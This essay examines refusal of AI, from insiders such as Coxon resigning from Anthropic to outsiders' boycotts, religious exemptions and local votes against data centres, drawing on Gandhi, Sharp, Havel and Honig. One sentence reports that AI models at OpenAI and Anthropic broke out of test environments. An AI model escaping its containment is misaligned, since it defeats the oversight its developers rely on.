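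Coxon had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he also called on other staff to rethink their work. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before he would have received any shares in Anthropic. This makes it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing for the company, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

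Coxon's departure prompted some who stayed to speak up, although Hirschman worried that exit drains an organisation of its critics. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as saying that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, another team leader there, made similar points. Employees can therefore warn the public without resigning, at least where their employer tolerates it.

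Senator Ted Cruz also responded within about two days, calling the risk "scary as hell". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk surged and that the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown.

Coxon deserves only part of the credit for this. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that summer that their models had broken out of test environments, and in July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to support ways of slowing development. Lichtenberg adds that the public had already turned against data centres. He also warns that a claim can seem more plausible just because people keep repeating it, so the reach of Coxon's post is no evidence that he was right. It is easier to show that Coxon changed the public conversation than that he changed what the companies do. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both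 said to be working on more powerful models.

### What a leaver still owes

How much a leaver should disclose depends on what they know. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but feared that competition would force it to cut corners. That fear was a judgement about the AI race, which outsiders can also judge from public facts. The engineer in the first section would have a greater duty to disclose if they had seen managers conceal a failed safety test, because outsiders couldn't find out about it unless somebody told them.

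Disclosure can be partial. The engineer could take the test results to a regulator and leave out details that would help criminals misuse the model. Turner's restraint about private conversations makes his account harder to check, but it is fair to colleagues who spoke to him in confidence.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first. He left without warning anyone, after learning late in 1944 that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. Security officers suspected him of spying, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues his real reasons, letting them think he was worried about his wife in Poland. His departure put no pressure on the others, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki eight months later.

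Rotblat's later work mattered much more. He turned to medical physics and campaigned against nuclear weapons for the rest of his life. In 1957 he helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament, and in 1995 he and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize. This is far more than anyone could demand of someone who spent less than a year on a project and left when his reason for joining no longer applied.

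A smaller contribution can be enough, but it should come early, because an insider's knowledge of a fast-moving industry soon goes out of date. The engineer might spend a few evenings explaining to a legislator's staff how the firm tests its models. Turner published a general version of his contract proposal, which employees of any company that sells AI to governments can use. That is some help to his former colleagues, who lost an energetic organiser when he resigned.

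The mathematician Norbert Wiener worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War, but after Hiroshima he would no longer do military research. When a scientist at an aircraft company asked him for a wartime paper that was useful for guided missiles, he refused in a letter that also served as a warning. The *Atlantic Monthly* published it in January 1947.

Two years later, an industrial corporation asked Wiener for advice on automatic machinery. He refused and wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers, to warn that such machines could replace factory workers and to offer the union his help. The corporation could still find another adviser, but Wiener's warning gave the union some time to prepare.

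## Refusal by people outside the AI industry

The car workers whom Norbert Wiener wanted to warn had not designed the machines that might replace them and had no job in automation to resign from. Most people are in the same position with AI. They can decline to use it, say publicly why, or join others in resisting it.

### How many people avoid AI

Fewer Americans avoid AI each year. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, report that 65 percent of US adults had used a language model in the week before a May 2026 survey, up from 52 percent in early 2025. Use is less common at work. *Working with the Machine* (American Foundation for the Blind, 2026) reports that 49 percent of workers never use AI in their roles. But many non-users are more like the bus driver than the teacher, because they have never made a decision about AI.

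People who dislike AI often use it anyway. The design agency Big Medium cites a 2025 Gallup study in which 64 percent of Americans planned to "resist using AI as long as possible". If as many still felt that way in May 2026, at least 29 percent of adults were both resisting AI and using it every week. *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* (Landymore, 2026) describes a similar pattern in a Pew poll, in which most people viewed AI negatively yet used it more than ever. Young adults are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves, according to *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026).

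People also have only partial control over whether they avoid AI completely. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, reports that 77 percent of US adults see these summaries at least sometimes. Even the teacher probably sees AI-written text when looking up train times, though scrolling past it contributes almost nothing to an AI company.

### Silent, declared and organised refusal

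People who abstain silently avoid contributing, and occasionally they also affect an institution's decisions, because institutions count their users. Waging Nonviolence's *10 reasons to resist AI* reports that Harvard cancelled a ChatGPT contract after an adviser said far fewer undergraduates had taken it up than the university expected. But those figures did not distinguish students who objected to OpenAI from students who preferred another chatbot, so they could not have shown Harvard what would satisfy the objectors.

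People who declare their refusal let others know the reason for it. If a teacher refuses to use an AI company's product and writes to the head of the school about how the company treats its data labelers, the head can ask the company about it or buy from another. Colleagues who share the objection also learn that someone else has it.

In an organised refusal, people refuse together, usually until the institution meets a demand. Suppose 30 of a school's 40 teachers won't use an AI marking tool until the school agrees that a teacher will check every grade. The head can end the dispute by agreeing. A single teacher who won't use AI whatever the school does gives the head much less reason to change anything.

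### Power that depends on cooperation

The case for organised refusal draws on a theory of power that Mohandas Gandhi set out in *Hind Swaraj* (1909). He argued that Indians had given India to the English and kept them there by trading with them and using their courts. In 1920 he launched a campaign of non-cooperation, in which Indians returned British honours, left government schools and stopped buying foreign cloth. Gandhi also urged them to spin their own cloth, which gave those who refused foreign cloth something else to wear. He called off the campaign in February 1922, after a crowd in Chauri Chaura set fire to a police station and killed more than twenty policemen. India did not become independent until 1947.

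Like Arendt, the American political scientist Gene Sharp thought that rulers depend on other people's support. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), he developed a general theory that rulers need people to accept their authority, work for them, lend them skills, supply them with materials and punish anyone who disobeys. He listed 198 methods of nonviolent action, including strikes, boycotts and refusing to pay taxes.

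The social scientist Brian Martin objected that this picture of a ruler and subjects suits a dictatorship better than a market economy, where power is spread among owners, customers and everyday routines. The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung argued that refusal works best when the powerful depend on the people who refuse. Otherwise, those people need allies on whom the powerful depend.

Galtung's point matters for outsiders. An AI company needs skilled staff, investors, customers, chips, electricity, land and permission from governments. The engineer can withhold a scarce skill. The bus driver buys nothing from the company and has no skill that it wants, so refusing to use a chatbot takes nothing away from it. But the driver's town may control land and water that the company needs, and the driver can vote there.

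### The greengrocer's sign

The Czech playwright Václav Havel thought that even one powerless person's refusal could threaten a government. In *The Power of the Powerless* (1978), an essay on life in communist Czechoslovakia, he describes a greengrocer who puts a sign in his shop window that reads, "Workers of the world, unite!" The greengrocer displays it because head office sent it with the vegetables, everyone displays one, and refusing could get him in trouble, not because he wants to share the slogan with anyone. The sign's real message is that he is obedient and wants to be left in peace. Havel adds that the greengrocer would be embarrassed to display a sign admitting he was afraid, and that the noble slogan hides his fear even from himself.

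A woman walking past hardly notices the sign, because she sees others like it everywhere and may have hung one in her own office corridor. Each sign adds a little to the pressure on everyone else to put one up. Havel concludes that people who go along with this are victims of the system and also help to maintain it.

Then one day the greengrocer takes down the sign, stops voting in elections he knows to be a farce, says what he thinks at meetings and supports the people his conscience tells him to support. Havel calls this living within the truth. The greengrocer loses his job as manager and goes to work in the warehouse for lower pay, and his children may lose their chance of higher education. Most of the people who punish him don't believe he deserves it, but they fear what will happen to them if they refuse. Havel thinks the authorities can't ignore the greengrocer, because the system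 relies on everyone pretending and he has shown that a person can stop.

Havel went to prison for his activities. The government fell in 1989 after huge demonstrations and a general strike, when the Soviet Union was no longer willing to send troops to save it. Individual refusals may have prepared people for this, but they did not bring down the government by themselves.

Waging Nonviolence argues that AI companies promote the idea that AI is inevitable because people who believe it won't resist. People in an ordinary workplace can profess support they don't feel, as the greengrocer did with his sign. Suppose 25 of the school's 40 teachers doubt that the marking tool is any good, but praise it in meetings because each thinks nearly everyone else likes it. If one teacher voices a doubt and four others agree, the rest have reason to reconsider what their colleagues think.

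The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* describes an experiment on how such shifts happen. In 2018, Damon Centola and colleagues had ten groups of about twenty people settle on a shared convention, then added people who secretly worked with the researchers to push for a different one. The newcomers generally won over a group once they made up about a quarter of it. But the participants gained by matching one another. Teachers deciding what counts as fair marking are in a broadly similar position, while someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has little reason to care what other cooks do.

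Chatbot users also differ from Havel's greengrocer in an important way. He lost only his safety by taking down his sign, which was otherwise of no use to him. Many people find chatbots helpful and will keep using them however many of their neighbours object.

### Bringing a refusal back to the city

The political theorist Bonnie Honig asks what should come after a refusal. In *A Feminist Theory of Refusal* (2021), she reads Euripides' tragedy the *Bacchae* as the story of a strike. The women of Thebes leave their looms and go to live on Mount Cithaeron, where they rest, celebrate and care for wild animals. When King Pentheus comes to spy on them, his mother Agave and the others mistake him for a lion and kill him. They return in triumph to the city, where Agave learns what she has done and goes into exile.

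Honig sees an arc of refusal in the play, though readers usually take the women to be mad. The women stop work, practise another way of living on the mountain outside the city, and then return to try to claim a place for it. She thinks the return is essential, because refusing only from outside leaves the city unchanged. The people who walk away from Omelas in Le Guin's story never complete this arc.

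The women's return is a disaster, so the play is an odd example to use in favour of going back. It does show that returning is risky and that other people may reject what the refusers have learned. The teacher could follow Honig's arc more safely by refusing the marking tool, meeting like-minded colleagues for a term to find quicker ways of marking by hand, and then presenting the results to the school's governors. Even if the governors said no, the meetings would have given the teachers something to propose the next time the tool made a mistake.

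### A duty to use the technology?

Other critics of withdrawal think people who object to AI should learn to use it. Charity Majors, a software executive, argued this in 2026 on her blog, charity.wtf. She accepts that AI companies have done serious harm, for example by training models on people's work without permission and by exploiting data labelers. But she argues that people always discover a technology's risks before they know how to govern it, and she sees this as a reason to get involved. She thinks people who understand a tool can criticise it precisely, set limits on its use and persuade others to listen, and that if everyone with scruples leaves, the least scrupulous people will decide what happens.

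Majors also distrusts the motives behind refusal. Her upbringing taught her to keep apart from a corrupt world, and she thinks the pursuit of purity easily turns into a performance that does nothing for people who are suffering. Williams's reply to the charge of moral self-indulgence applies here too, because someone may refuse to use AI purely out of concern for the data labelers.

Her argument is strongest for its main audience, people who work in technology. She says she has more influence over how the software industry uses AI than over elections or the climate. A programmer whose team is deciding how to check AI-written code can say the same. But learning to write prompts would give the bus driver no say over the cameras, and the driver already knows what is wrong with them.

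People can also understand a technology without adopting it. A teacher who criticises automated marking ought to know how well it works, but could find out by comparing the tool's grades for thirty essays with their own. The teacher could do this without an account if a colleague had already run the essays through the tool.

Engagement has drawbacks that Majors says little about. It can lend an institution legitimacy. A company that invites ten critics onto an advisory panel can tell legislators that it has consulted its critics, even if it ignores their advice. Engagement can also create dependence. *Rainy Day Thoughts on AI*, a blog post by a programmer who had lost his job, draws a comparison with long-haul flights, which people were hooked on by the time they realised how much harm jet emissions do to the climate. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 39 percent of users said they were growing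 overly dependent on language models for answers. If a school lets a chatbot do its marking for three years and fills the time saved with extra classes, its teachers can no longer credibly threaten to go back to marking by hand.

Much of what Majors recommends doesn't require using AI. She suggests that colleagues agree on days without it, and that voters remove politicians who gave data centres tax breaks. These suggestions support a duty to take part in decisions about AI, which is different from a duty to use it. A New York Times advice columnist, whom Big Medium quotes, treats the two as one duty in answering a reader who considers AI immoral. The columnist says an objector owes the community "more than just a private protest", and so advises the reader to use AI in limited ways and to join a labour or climate group, though the reader could join a group without using AI.

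### Two workers who won exemptions

Erin Maus, a software engineer at a large tech-entertainment company in North Carolina, asked her employer in April 2026 to excuse her from using AI. She is a Unitarian Universalist, and said AI's ethical and environmental harms conflicted with her religious beliefs. According to Religion Clause's *Will Next Battles for Religious Accommodation Be Objections To AI?* (2026), she consulted an employment lawyer and her local minister, and the company agreed in mid-May. Gizmodo reports that she now writes and reviews code by hand.

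Her case helped inspire David Durman, who helps researchers at the University of Kentucky prepare grant applications. Mehta (2026) explains in *Atheist wins "religious exemption" to get out of using AI at work* that Durman had never had to use AI but feared that the university would come to expect it. With help from the American Humanist Association, he asked for an exemption in August and received it in September. He must still do his work, and his colleagues may still use AI.

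Both workers relied on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which defines religion broadly and requires employers to accommodate sincere religious beliefs unless doing so would cause undue hardship. Since the Supreme Court decided *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), employers claiming undue hardship have had to show substantial increased costs. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Religious Objections at Work Emerge as New Employer Concern* (2026), lawyers advise employers to consider each request carefully.

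Neither exemption sets a legal precedent, because no court ruled on either request. *The right to not use AI at work* (Nugent, 2026) describes the cases as little more than bosses and staff agreeing on how to do their jobs. Another employer could refuse the same request, and a judge might then have to decide whether the belief was religious and how much an exemption would burden the employer. The teacher might do worse than Durman, because Law360 distinguishes religious objections from purely secular ones, and a court could regard an objection to how AI companies behave as a political opinion.

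Nugent also questions Durman's reasoning. Durman says his beliefs require him to take personal responsibility for the morality of his actions, but Nugent thinks he could do that by reading an AI system's output and applying his own judgement. This doesn't fully answer Durman, who says that working through problems is how he develops as a moral person, and that handing over this work undercuts "my ability to be a moral actor" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Man Granted Religious Exemption Against Using AI at Work*). Checking somebody else's reasoning may not develop the same ability as reasoning for oneself.

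The exemptions changed only what two people do at work. But because Maus refused publicly, Durman could learn from her example, which she could not have done if Maus had quietly avoided the software.

### The campaign to quit ChatGPT

Some people have organised boycotts of AI products. In 2025, New Yorkers defaced subway advertisements for an AI companion called Friend, and their vandalism inspired a campaign called Boycott AI. A much larger boycott, QuitGPT, began in early 2026, after news that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given millions of dollars to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Donald Trump.

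TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reported an early count of more than 17,000 pledges. In *Raving Against the Machine*, a later interview, the organisers said 4.5 million people had joined through social media and a petition. People could join without cancelling anything, and the organisers estimated that they had caused more than 200,000 cancellations, or about 4 for every 100 people who joined. Nobody has independently verified the organisers' figures.

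*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower that US uninstalls of ChatGPT were 295 percent higher on February 28 than the day before, as people reacted to OpenAI's Pentagon deal. The organisers put the rise at nearly 600 percent. Yet the number of Americans using the app each day was only 2 percent lower than a week earlier. A large percentage rise in uninstalls can have little effect on daily use because few people uninstall an app on a normal day. If 1 user in 1,000 usually does so, a 295 percent rise brings the number to about 4 in 1,000.

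The drop did not last. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reports that by June the app had 62 percent more users than a year before. Many people who left also seem to have gone to another AI company. Lee reports that US downloads of Anthropic's Claude rose 51 percent on February 28. The organisers say they are not against AI, so switching to a competitor doesn't count as a failure by their standards. They want OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump and to the industry's political committees, and the company to keep its models out of mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. But a person who thinks the whole industry is harming society achieves little by switching from one chatbot to another.

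The boycott may have had more effect on OpenAI's contract than on its number of users. After the backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "We shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday." eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reports that he planned to amend the deal to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens. TechSpot describes the new safeguards as full of obvious loopholes. The press and competitors' staff were also criticizing OpenAI, so the boycott was at most partly responsible for the changes.

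QuitGPT's organisers have since moved from refusing a product to electoral politics, much as Honig would recommend. Their campaign *Bleeding the Future* has brought together more than 50 organisations to ask politicians to reject money from Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include Brockman.

### Voting on data centres

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the buildings that house the computers used to train and run AI models. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that 40 of the 41 results went against the industry. Voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres, including five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. Nine of the 40 results were non-binding. The industry won only in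 Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement.

*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that more than half of these measures began as citizens' initiatives. Conserve Ohio, a grassroots group, supported restrictions in ten cities and villages. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the group won in all ten, with more than 70 percent of the vote in several. Pro-industry political committees spent millions of dollars on races around the country, with little success.

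These results fit Sharp's theory better than the boycott does. A data centre needs land, power and local permission, and if a town's voters can withhold permission, the company can't get it from anyone else in that town. People who didn't understand language models, or who used ChatGPT every day, could still vote for a ban, and their votes counted as much as an engineer's. In Hirschman's terms, this is voice, and a person who had given up on politics out of disgust with AI would have missed the chance to use it.

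But the results don't show that outsiders can control what AI does to society. Mahoney reports that voters were angry about utility bills and pollution, which a company could address without changing its models. A town's ban also doesn't stop a welfare office from using a faulty AI system. And companies can build elsewhere, much as employers can replace a worker who resigns. The project may go to a town with less power to resist, and Mahoney notes that data centres are already more likely to be in communities of colour.

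Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026) gives city restrictions much less weight than state bans. Local opposition can still have a large combined effect. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed between January and March, though the delayed projects may still go ahead. Local campaigns can also influence state politics. According to MultiState, communities turned to ballot measures after Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium. Ruddock reports that the next governors of Maine and Georgia have called for a pause in construction.

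### When refusing costs a job

Durman and Maus kept their jobs, but other workers may have to choose between using AI and losing theirs. Suppose an advertising agency tells a copywriter to produce twenty product descriptions a day with a chatbot instead of five without one. The copywriter supports two children and has two months of savings. Nobody could reasonably demand that the copywriter resign, especially since the agency would soon find a replacement. The demand would be more reasonable if the copywriter had a wealthy spouse and three other job offers.

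People who can't afford to refuse still have other responsibilities. The copywriter can answer honestly if clients ask how the agency writes its descriptions, and can talk to colleagues about jointly asking for limits. The law firm Stinson points out that US labour law may protect employees who raise concerns about workplace AI together. This protection, under the National Labor Relations Act, doesn't depend on religious belief, but it doesn't cover government employees, so a public school teacher would have to rely on state law.

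Organising can also reduce what individuals lose by refusing. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike for almost five months, partly over AI. Their new contract bars studios from requiring writers to use it, although writers may choose to if the studio agrees. The strikers lost months of work, but a writer who objects to AI can now decline to use it without giving up the job. Workers who could not risk refusing alone may be able to support a campaign for a rule like this.

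People who resist AI should also consider whose livelihood depends on it. PBS reports that building-trades unions still support data centres because so many of their members work on them. An electrician who expected two years of work on a data centre loses that work when voters ban the project. The ban may still be right, but voters should weigh that loss, and they could press the town to start other building work sooner.

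Someone who is already losing work to AI has a different complaint. Suppose a translator's main client now pays half the old rate for correcting machine translations. By accepting, the translator helps the client replace human translators, but has little choice and bears much of the harm. Young would still give the translator, like the sweatshop workers, some responsibility for changing the trade, but it would be unfair to make that share large. The client and the readers who enjoy cheaper books have more time and money to spare, and they have no grounds to complain if the translator spends the evenings training for another job instead of going to campaign meetings.
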